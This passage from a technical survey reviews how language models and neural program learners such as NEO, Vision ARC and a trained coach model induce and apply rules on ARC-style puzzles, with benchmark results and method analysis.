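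People relied on unintended rules much less. In an earlier study, they solved 73% of the same puzzles from pictures, while o3 solved 75.6% with text input and access to Python. The human data include rules only for correct grids, and the researchers could not classify 19% of them. Of the rest, 91% were intended, 4% unintended and 5% wrong. For o3's correct grids, 27% of the rules were unintended or wrong, three times the human share of 9%. People never worked with the digits in the text input, which might have led them to similar shortcuts. But the digits don't explain the whole difference, because o3's share was 30% when it also worked from images.

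The table, based on the published percentages, gives the number of rules of each kind and the share that led to a correct grid. The models had a medium reasoning budget and access to Python.

| Model | Input | Intended rules | Correct grid | Unintended rules | Correct grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 275 | 96% | 137 | 55% |
| o3 | Images | 192 | 51% | 89 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 276 | 77% | 70 | 36% |
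| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 69 | 28% | 14 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 221 | 95% | 105 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 113 | 19% | 27 | 4% |

With text input, o3 almost always produced the right grid when it stated the intended rule. When it stated an unintended rule that fit every demonstration, the grid was right only slightly more than half the time. Such rules accounted for 61 of its 117 wrong grids, and intended rules for 11, so o3's main problem with text was finding the right rule.

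Claude and o3 stated the intended rule about equally often (276 and 275 times), but Claude produced 99 fewer correct grids. About 20 of Claude's wrong grids had the right content in the wrong format. Most of the remaining difference arose because Claude more often produced a wrong grid after stating the intended rule, and because o3 stated more unintended rules and got more correct grids from them. A reader who compared only output accuracy would conclude that o3 was much better at finding the intended rules.

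The models had much more trouble applying rules when the grids were images. o3 stated 30% fewer intended rules, and the share of those that led to a correct grid fell from 96% to 51%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or placed objects slightly out of position. In 49% to 77% of the image tasks, depending on the model, the researchers found an error that seemed to come at least partly from misreading the picture.

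The rule a model states for a puzzle can also change from one attempt to the next. The researchers gave each model 48 test cases three times, using text without Python. The rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The overall rates barely changed across the three runs, so they are more reliable than any single example of a model's rule.

In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that label colors with symbols such as "!" and "?". This resembles the renaming test for logic rules, since a rule about colors should not depend on their labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 77% and 81% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. The model may have done worse with symbols because its rules depended on numbers, or because it had difficulty reading grids in an unfamiliar notation. The researchers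 did not sort the rules in this experiment, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the scores.

### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than apply it to a new input. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) test five other uses with the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For each task, they use one program to generate new input-output pairs and another to compute the correct output for any suitable input.

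| Use | What the model has to do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Write the rule as a Python program | Correct outputs for the task's own pairs and about 300 others |
| Classify | Judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule | All five judgments correct |
| Generate | Make a new pair that follows the rule | The output is correct for the model's own input |
| Edit | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | The repaired pair follows the rule and stays close to the original |
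| Invert | Find an input for a given output | The rule turns that input into the output |

The study tested five models, mostly at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the tasks in the standard format, and the paper describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated. But the share of tasks in which a model passed all five other uses was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its standard score. Claude fell from 87.6% to 37.6%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 72.9% to 20.6%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest standard score, 63.4%, but passed all five other uses in 38.6% of tasks, slightly more than Claude. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

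Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five uses. A model that passed each use in 85% of tasks, independently of the others, would pass all five in only 44%. The real models did 7 to 19 points better than such a calculation predicts, because they tended to pass several uses on easy tasks and fail several on hard ones. The benchmark also checks some uses more strictly than others. A program has to work on hundreds of pairs, while an inverted input has to work for only one output, so it is unsurprising that defining was among the hardest uses and inverting the easiest.

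To find out whether the variety of uses matters, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed all five uses. Trying each use once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single use five times did so in 20.2%. Varying the uses exposed more failures, but most failures would also appear if the tester repeated one use.

New examples of the same rules had a larger effect. When the researchers drew ten new sets of examples for each of the 20 tasks, GPT-5.4 failed on at least one set in 15 tasks. Instead of asking for new programs, they ran the original ones, which execute a rule the same way every time, on up to 10,000 more inputs. None of the programs changed from passing to failing, so all the new failures came from the other four uses, in which the model has to work with the rule directly.

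The researchers also compared each model's program with its answers in the other uses. When the program was correct on the task's own examples but another answer was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. The researchers interpret this as models contradicting rules they have stated correctly. Much of this disagreement follows from the definitions. An answer counts as wrong if it conflicts with the official rule, so a program that matches the official rule has to disagree with it. In the 21% of cases where the program and the answer agree, both depart from the official rule in the same way, so the model may have found another rule that fits the demonstrations.

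The model also did each task in a separate conversation, so when it classified or repaired a pair, it could not see the program it had written and had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations. Since the rules in the ConceptARC study often changed between attempts, some contradictions may come from the model inferring a different rule rather than failing to apply the same one. Giving the model its own program before the other four tasks would show how many errors remain when the rule stays fixed.

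Familiarity with the tasks may have helped the models, because the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks were reportedly in the training data of at least some of them. The researchers therefore wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, and kept a task only if at least one colleague who had not written it could solve it. The models passed all five uses in 1% to 8% of attempts. They had particular difficulty with pairs that contained a human mistake, accepting 47% to 71% of them as valid. Such mistakes often come from a plausible misreading of the rule, so they are closer to the right answer than a random change to a cell's color.

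A program can also fail because the test applies a broader rule than the demonstrations show. In one ARC task, every demonstration is a 3 × 3 grid with one gray cell per row, and the position of the gray cell determines the color of the whole row. An older generator extends this to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Only about 3% of the models' programs passed when the researchers tested them on that generator's examples. Most solvers would have no reason to infer the wider rule from the demonstrations, so the low pass rate is weak evidence about whether the models understood the original task.

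### Wrong grids without a stated rule

BabyTheorist prompts language models for only the output grid, so the tester has no stated rule to examine. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since surpassed, solved 51% to 64% of the first-level tasks, depending on the mode, and 30% to 40% of the eighth-level tasks.

Unlike NEO, GPT-5.6 Sol was not trained on the benchmark's observations. With one object per scene, NEO scored 86% at the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58% and 64% in its two modes. GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed NEO when scenes had more objects, scoring 51% to NEO's 37% with two objects and 52% to 23% with three. General reasoning seems to help more with choosing objects and combining operations than with getting the exact effect of a single operation right, although the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

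Baek and colleagues examined the 175 wrong answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave on 400 first-level tasks. Of these, 21 were not valid grids. In 89 of the other 154, the shapes and colors were right and only the positions were wrong. In 40 of these 89, the model had made a required change to an object's appearance, so it had done more than copy the input objects to the wrong places.

In one case, the model should have moved a two-cell-high object up by its own height, but it moved the object up three cells. If the objects in the support pairs were all three cells high, the model may have correctly applied a rule that moves every object up three cells. If they had other heights, a counting error is more likely. The support pairs can therefore help explain an error even when the model doesn't state its rule.

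GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68% of single-step tasks and 49% of multi-step tasks. In one three-step task, the program reflected one object and then rotated the other twice. The model's answer showed the reflection but no rotation. It may have missed the rotations in the support pairs, or recognized them and left them out of its answer. As with NEO's wrong-object errors, Baek and colleagues warn that the outputs cannot show which step failed.

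Two more tests could separate these possibilities. A tester could state the true rule and ask the model to apply it, to measure only how well it executes a rule. The tester could also ask the model to write its rule as a program, then run the program with software that executes it exactly, as SolverLearner does, to measure how well the model forms rules. A model that did well on both tests but badly on the original task would have trouble combining the two steps.

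### Running a rule or rating it

A rule in words needs a person or another model to carry it out, and either may misunderstand it or fill in missing details. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write the rule and a second to apply it. The first, the inducer, receives three examples but not the query. It writes a general rule, a procedure of three to six steps, and a description of when the rule applies. The second, the solver, receives this text and the query and gives an answer, which counts only if it matches the correct one.

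Models usually answered less accurately from a written rule than directly from the examples. On reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 74% to 62%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 84% to 79%. The three smaller models lost 15 to 21 points. The written rule may have left out something useful, or the models may have relied on similarities to particular examples when answering directly, as in *MIRAGE*.

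Removing the procedure lowered accuracy more than removing the general statement of the rule. In experiments with the 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to write rules, accuracy on these tasks was 63% with all three parts, 40% without the general rule and 3% without the procedure. But the procedure also tells the solver how to format its answer. Without it, a solver that understands the rule could still fail an exact-match test, so the drop to 3% doesn't show that the solver misunderstood the task.

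The same paper includes a scheme for rating rules without running them. GPT-5 receives the task description, the three examples and the rule, and gives the rule a score from 1 to 5 on four questions:

- *Abstraction*: does it state a general principle?
- *Coverage*: do all three examples support it?
- *Copying*: does it repeat the content of a single example? Here a high score is bad.
- *Transferability*: would it help with new cases of the same task?

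The prompt's example of a bad rule comes from a task about judging product reviews: "If the review mentions battery life dying quickly, classify it as Negative." This rule should receive the worst score on all four questions because it only restates one review. A rating can reveal this kind of copying before anyone has to find a suitable query. The paper does not report average ratings, so readers can't compare them with how well the same rules worked.

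A high transferability rating is only a prediction that a rule will work on new inputs, because the judge never receives a query with its answer and nobody applies the rule to one. The rule "delete the most frequent color" is general, fits all the examples and copies none of them, so a judge could reasonably rate it highly. But the rule depends on gray being the most common color, and applying it to a grid with more blue cells than gray ones would show that it fails.

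In another comparison, GPT-5 judged pairs of rules, one written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model and one by GPT-5 itself. It preferred the smaller model's rules for correctness and transferability, but not for conciseness or ease of execution. The judge received only a task description and the two rules, without any examples, so it judged correctness from the text alone. Wang and colleagues also tested the rules with a fixed solver on five types of task. The solver answered correctly in 78% to 99% of cases with the smaller model's rules, and in 40% to 90% with GPT-5's. These results agree with the judge's preference on correctness, and they also show how much better the smaller model's rules worked.

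A rating also cannot show how a rule's success depends on the solver. In one task, the solver must decide whether a traveler following directions on a grid ends up back at the start. An untrained inducer wrote a rule that correctly included tracking the moves and checking for the starting point, but also repeated the route from one of the examples. The solver followed that route instead of the new one and answered "yes", although the new route ends two steps east and two steps north of the start. A judge might approve of the general instruction and not expect the repeated route to mislead the solver.

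The researchers also tried the trained inducer with solvers of four sizes from the same model family. Accuracy was 62% with 4 billion parameters, 63% with 8 billion, 51% with 14 billion and 61% with 32 billion. Because the inducer was the same each time, a rating of its rules could not have predicted that the 14-billion-parameter solver would do worst. Even a test that applies a rule measures how well it works with a particular solver, so a tester who wants to know whether the rule itself is clear should try it with several.

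## Training and selecting rules so that they transfer

The Neural Theorizer (NEO) trains on separate before-and-after pairs, so its reconstruction error doesn't measure whether a rule works on a second input. Baek and colleagues add a penalty on program length and a loss that keeps the intermediate states realistic, both meant to favor reusable steps.

### The length penalty

In training, NEO builds a program of up to K symbols and draws the result after each one. It then keeps the number of symbols k* with the lowest weighted error:

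```
k* = the k that minimizes  λ^k · ℓ(y, ŷₖ)
```

Here ℓ is the reconstruction error and ŷₖ is the drawing after k symbols. If λ is greater than 1, every further symbol multiplies the error by λ, so an extra symbol is worth adding only if it cuts the error to less than 1/λ of its previous value. This penalty on length comes from the *minimum description length* principle. Baek and colleagues assume that the shortest adequate programs use the most reusable parts.

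Suppose that an object moves two cells right and one cell up, and that NEO picks "right", "right", "up" and then a symbol that changes almost nothing. With invented errors, the selection works like this:

| Symbols | Error | Error × 1.2^k | Error × 0.95^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.432 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.020 | **0.035** | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.039 | **0.015** |

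With λ = 1.2, NEO keeps three symbols because the fourth lowers the error by too little. It keeps the useless fourth symbol when λ = 0.95, because that weighting favors length.

The choice of λ also affects what NEO learns, because training adjusts the networks only through the selected drawing. Early in training, when no symbol works well yet, one symbol for a whole combination might give an error of 0.30 and two separate symbols an error of 0.27. With λ = 1.2, the weighted errors are 0.36 and 0.39, so NEO selects the single symbol and training improves it further. With λ = 0.95, they are 0.29 and 0.24, so training improves the two separate symbols instead. A strong penalty can therefore keep NEO from learning separate symbols for the parts of a combination.

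The paper defines λ as greater than 1, but it lists settings of 0.95 for GridWorld at the two smaller training shares and 1.00 at the largest. In arithmetic, λ falls from 1.01 to 0.99 during training, and only the image experiments keep λ at or above 1 throughout. NEO's settings in BabyTheorist range from 0.9 to 1.2. In GridWorld, then, NEO found the four moves with a mild preference for longer programs, so its success is not evidence that a preference for shorter ones helps. Preferring longer programs doesn't necessarily fill them with useless moves, because an extra move usually takes an object away from its target.

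### The grounding loss

The second device concerns the states between the first and last symbol. The reconstruction error checks only the selected drawing, so an earlier state could be something that no real grid would produce. The grounding loss decodes each state into a grid, encodes that grid again, and penalizes the difference:

```
L_state = Σₖ ‖ sₖ − stop[ encode(decode(sₖ)) ] ‖²
```

The "stop" means that training treats the re-encoded state as a fixed target. The loss therefore changes the network that applies the symbols, which learns to produce states like those of real observations. This loss has a weight of 0.1 in the total loss for GridWorld and image editing, and 0.5 for arithmetic.

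This also matters for answer copying. The network that applies the symbols doesn't receive the step number, but an unrestricted state could carry a hidden mark recording that one symbol has already been applied, and the next symbol's effect could depend on that mark. Re-encoding the decoded grid removes anything not visible in it, so the loss discourages such marks but doesn't eliminate them, as NEO's inconsistent moves after a rotation in BabyTheorist show.

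### Checking for the right parts

Baek and colleagues use two measures to find out whether the learned symbols correspond to the hidden primitives. *Primitiveness* uses test pairs made with a single primitive and counts how many of them at least one symbol can reproduce exactly:

```
primitiveness = average over pairs (x, y) of
                1 if some symbol turns x into exactly y, otherwise 0
```

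A score of 1 means that the symbols together cover every primitive on every test input. But the best symbol can differ from pair to pair, so two symbols that each move an object up correctly on a different half of the grids would count as full coverage of "up". A larger codebook creates more chances for this.

The *code-to-primitive alignment* is a table that shows whether individual symbols are consistent. It has a row for each symbol and a column for each primitive, and each entry counts the test inputs on which the two give the same output. If a symbol means "right", its row has a high count under "right" and zeros elsewhere. A symbol for "right, then down" matches none of the four moves. Both measures require the true primitives, so they work on a synthetic benchmark but not on ordinary video.

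The table shows how changing one part of NEO at a time affected results in GridWorld at the smallest training share. The last two rows also use the larger codebook.

| Version | Transfer: familiar | Transfer: held-out | Transfer: longer | Self: familiar | Self: held-out | Self: longer | Primitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 6 symbols | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.845 | 0.914 | 0.934 | 0.853 | 1.000 |
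| No grounding loss | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 36 symbols | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.930 | 0.962 | 0.980 | 0.935 | 1.000 |
| 36 symbols, λ = 1.2 | 0.621 | 0.160 | 0.169 | 0.732 | 0.228 | 0.221 | 0.213 |
| 36 symbols, λ = 0.8 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.748 | 0.916 | 0.859 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Without the grounding loss, NEO can't reproduce even its training examples. This is surprising, since removing a constraint should make them easier to fit. Baek and colleagues think the states drift so far from those of real grids that later symbols have no stable effect. NEO therefore needs the loss to train at all, but the result doesn't show that a version without it would learn to copy answers, because that version learned nothing useful.

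NEO still found the four moves despite the oversized codebook. With λ = 1.2, however, many symbols stood for several moves at once, and transfer to held-out programs fell to 0.160. Primitiveness was 0.213, close to the one in four moves that occurs alone in training, so this version seems to have learned little that it could not observe directly.

In the last row, the transfer score on held-out programs (0.956) is unexpectedly almost 10 points higher than the self-explanation score (0.859). An executor can fail on the support and succeed on the query, but with one support pair per task the opposite should happen about as often, and the test has far too many tasks for chance to explain the difference. The paper doesn't comment on it. The transfer score may be a misprint for 0.856, which would fit the pattern of the other rows, but this is unconfirmed.

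### Sampling programs and taking a vote

A model can know all the right parts and still put them together wrongly, as NEO does on long multiplications. Baek and colleagues therefore let it try many programs for the same support pair:

1. At each step, pick a symbol at random, with higher probability for those the choosing network rates more highly. Repeat until there are B complete programs, and cut each to its best length.
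2. Discard every program that does not reproduce the support output exactly.
3. Of the rest, take the program that occurs most often and run it on the query. If none is left, the task counts as a failure.

The query output plays no part in this. In arithmetic, with B = 1,024, the scores on programs longer than any in training changed as follows:

| Training share | One program: self | One program: transfer | Sampling: self | Sampling: transfer |
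|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.620 | 0.524 |
| 0.66 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.766 | 0.696 |
| 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.799 | 0.707 |

At the two larger shares, transfer rises from about 0.02 to about 0.7, which is further evidence that NEO's main problem with long programs is choosing the symbols. But the search is slow, taking 4.9 seconds for a batch of 512 tasks, about 177 times as long as building one program per task.

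Sampling also widens the gap between the two scores, because it selects programs by their fit to the support. Between 9% and 15% of the selected programs fail on the query. This could not happen with exact arithmetic, because multiplying a nonzero number by two different factors always gives different results. The failures must come from the learned executor, whose errors can make a wrong program fit the support or a correct one fail on the query.

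The vote partly protects against such accidents, since a correct program should turn up more often than one that fits only because of an error. But it compares programs as sequences of symbols, so different ways of writing the same rule are counted separately. For example, the program ×5, ×5, ×5, ×5, ×3, ×2 can be written in 30 different orders, which split the votes for that rule. Grouping programs by their results on a few other inputs would avoid this without needing additional answers.

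### Refining a continuous code

A continuous code allows another kind of search. Starting from the encoder's code z, the refined baseline repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes the support output more likely:

```
z ← z + η · ∇z log p(y | x, z)
```

In GridWorld and arithmetic, refining the code with step size η raised the self-explanation score but not the transfer score. Refinement improves the code's fit to y, and storing y more accurately improves that fit just as well as encoding a better rule.

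Baek and colleagues compared answers before and after refinement on the simplest tasks in BabyTheorist. Refinement corrected wrong answers on 3.80% of queries but made right answers wrong on 3.37%, a net gain of only about 13 in 2,944 tasks.

Refinement can work much better than this. Macfarlane and Bonnet tested it in the Latent Program Network on a puzzle in which a blue pixel marks where to paste a 4 × 4 pattern, and the examples show which pattern to use. A version trained without refinement solved 3.2% of new grids using the encoder's first code and 67.5% after 100 refinement steps. Another version took one refinement step on every training example, so the network learned to produce codes that refinement could improve. Its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 99.5%. On patterns unlike those in training, 100 steps raised its accuracy from 0% to 88%. Randomly sampling 250 codes and keeping the best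 one reached only 10.2%.

The Latent Program Network gains more from refinement than the baseline in BabyTheorist, more likely because of its grouped training, in which a code never contains the answer it has to predict. A search through codes can find a transferable rule only if the network has learned to represent such rules. Fitting a code to several examples at once, so that a stored answer to one doesn't help with the rest, is a less likely explanation, because the BabyTheorist baseline also fits two to five pairs together and gains almost nothing. The two studies also differ in their tasks, networks and number of refinement steps, so this comparison cannot establish the cause.

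### Putting the rule in one place

Refinement at test time raises another problem when it changes both the code and the executor, because the rule can end up in either. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Vision ARC, a network that solves ARC puzzles as images. Vision ARC represents each task by a *task embedding*, a list of 512 numbers that steers a main network with about 18 million adjustable weights. For a new task, the original method starts from a random embedding and trains it together with the main network on the demonstration pairs.

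The embedding often stayed close to its random initial values. Freezing it at random values or at zero hardly lowered performance, so most of the task-specific learning went into the main network. Deliège and colleagues first train only the embedding, with the main network frozen, and then train the main network with the embedding frozen. In the first step, anything the model learns about the task has to go into the embedding.

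To check the result, the researchers made puzzles from 15 known rules, which combine up to two of four simple changes, such as moving a cell left or enlarging it. They fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings of one training task per rule and used it to identify the rules of 150 new tasks. It was right for 100% of the embeddings from the new first step and 11.3% of those from the original method, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The original embeddings did contain some information about the rules, since a classifier fitted to embeddings that the original method produced at test time identified 39.2% of them.

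Better embeddings brought smaller gains in solved puzzles. On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts each, the full two-step method solved 55.2% and the original solved 53.8%, a difference of about six tasks and well within sampling error. On ConceptARC, the share solved rose more, from 32.5% to 37.5%. With the embedding alone, the model solved 17.2% of the ARC tasks, so it usually had to change the executor as well.

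A second artificial set shows the limits of representing a rule as a single vector. Its 121 rules move an object by up to five cells horizontally and vertically. After training on some of these moves, the model could usually find an embedding for a new move that lay between familiar ones, but not for one outside their range. For example, it had learned to move objects one and three cells right, but the researchers found no embedding that moved them four. A model trained only on purely horizontal or vertical moves could not combine the two. NEO can reach longer distances by applying the same symbol repeatedly.

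*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a system with a similar design, which also learns its own primitives and runs sequences of them through a shared interpreter. Baek and colleagues point out that this system trains on examples grouped by rule, while NEO has to learn without that grouping.

### Trying a rule on the other support pairs

If a task has several support pairs, a model can test candidate rules on them before it answers the query. In BabyTheorist, the continuous baseline, the codebook baseline and NEO try the candidate rule from each pair on all the support inputs and keep the most successful one. Baek and colleagues call this *cross-pair validation*. If rules tie, the model takes the shorter program, and if the programs are equally long, the one from the earlier pair.

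Suppose the supports are 6 → 60, 9 → 90 and 5 → 50, and the candidates are "add 54", "multiply by 10" and "always answer 50". Multiplying by 10 gets all three pairs right, while the other two rules get only their own pair right. The procedure therefore rejects a copied answer when another candidate gets more pairs right. If every candidate is a copy, each gets one pair right, and the model has to submit a copy.

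Getting every support right predicts success on the query better for some models than for others. On first-level tasks with one object, when the selected rule got every support right, NEO answered 92% of the queries correctly and the continuous baseline only 26%. A continuous code may work on another input because that input happens to resemble the one it was induced from, and then it may still fail on the next. Choosing among several candidates makes such a coincidence more likely. The selected rule therefore still has to be tested on the query, even if its support score is perfect.

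### Rewarding transfer itself

All of these methods select or improve a rule by its fit to examples the model already has. If the trainer can group examples by rule, success on a *different* example can serve as the reward. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, do this with written advice. One language model, the actor, attempts a problem. A second model, the coach, reads the attempt and writes notes, and the actor tries again with the notes. Only the coach is trained, by reinforcement learning, and its reward takes one of two forms:

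```
same-instance reward  = 1 if the actor solves problem x
                        with the notes from x, otherwise 0

cross-instance reward = share of other problems z that the actor
                        solves with the notes from x
```

The first reward corresponds to the self-explanation score and the second to the transfer score, here averaged over seven or eight other problems. Notes can also contain a candidate answer, which the coach has to work out from the attempt because it doesn't receive the solution. If that answer is right, the first reward gives it full credit.

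Two of the tasks are the text games FrozenLake, where the player has to cross a 3 × 3 board with two holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target. The instructions leave out some of the rules, which are the same on every board, so the actor has to discover them by playing. In both games, the actor succeeded far more often on new boards with notes from a coach trained with the cross-instance reward than without notes. These notes also worked better on new boards than notes from a coach trained with the same-instance reward.

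The published sample notes show the difference, though part of it comes from the prompts, which asked for facts about the current board in one case and general rules in the other. The same-instance note lists the positions of the holes and a route around them. The cross-instance note describes the game in general terms but also recommends a fixed route (down, right, right, down), which leads into a hole on the board in the same-instance note. With the start and the goal in opposite corners, 19 placements of two holes leave a safe route, and the recommended route is safe in 6 of them. Such advice can earn part of the cross-instance reward without being a general rule.

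The cross-instance reward helped little in mathematics. The table shows the actor's percentage accuracy on new problems for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

| Actor and coach | No notes | Notes from untrained coach | Notes from trained coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 64.4 | 49.9 | 51.3 |
| 4 billion parameters | 71.0 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| 8 billion parameters | 77.2 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

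For the two smaller models, notes from another problem did more harm than good, even after training. Notes did help when the actor retried the *same* problem. With a coach trained for that purpose, the 4-billion-parameter actor improved from 67.7% to 78.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. A mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs, and its solution rarely helps with the next problem, whereas all boards of a game share the rules that the instructions left out.
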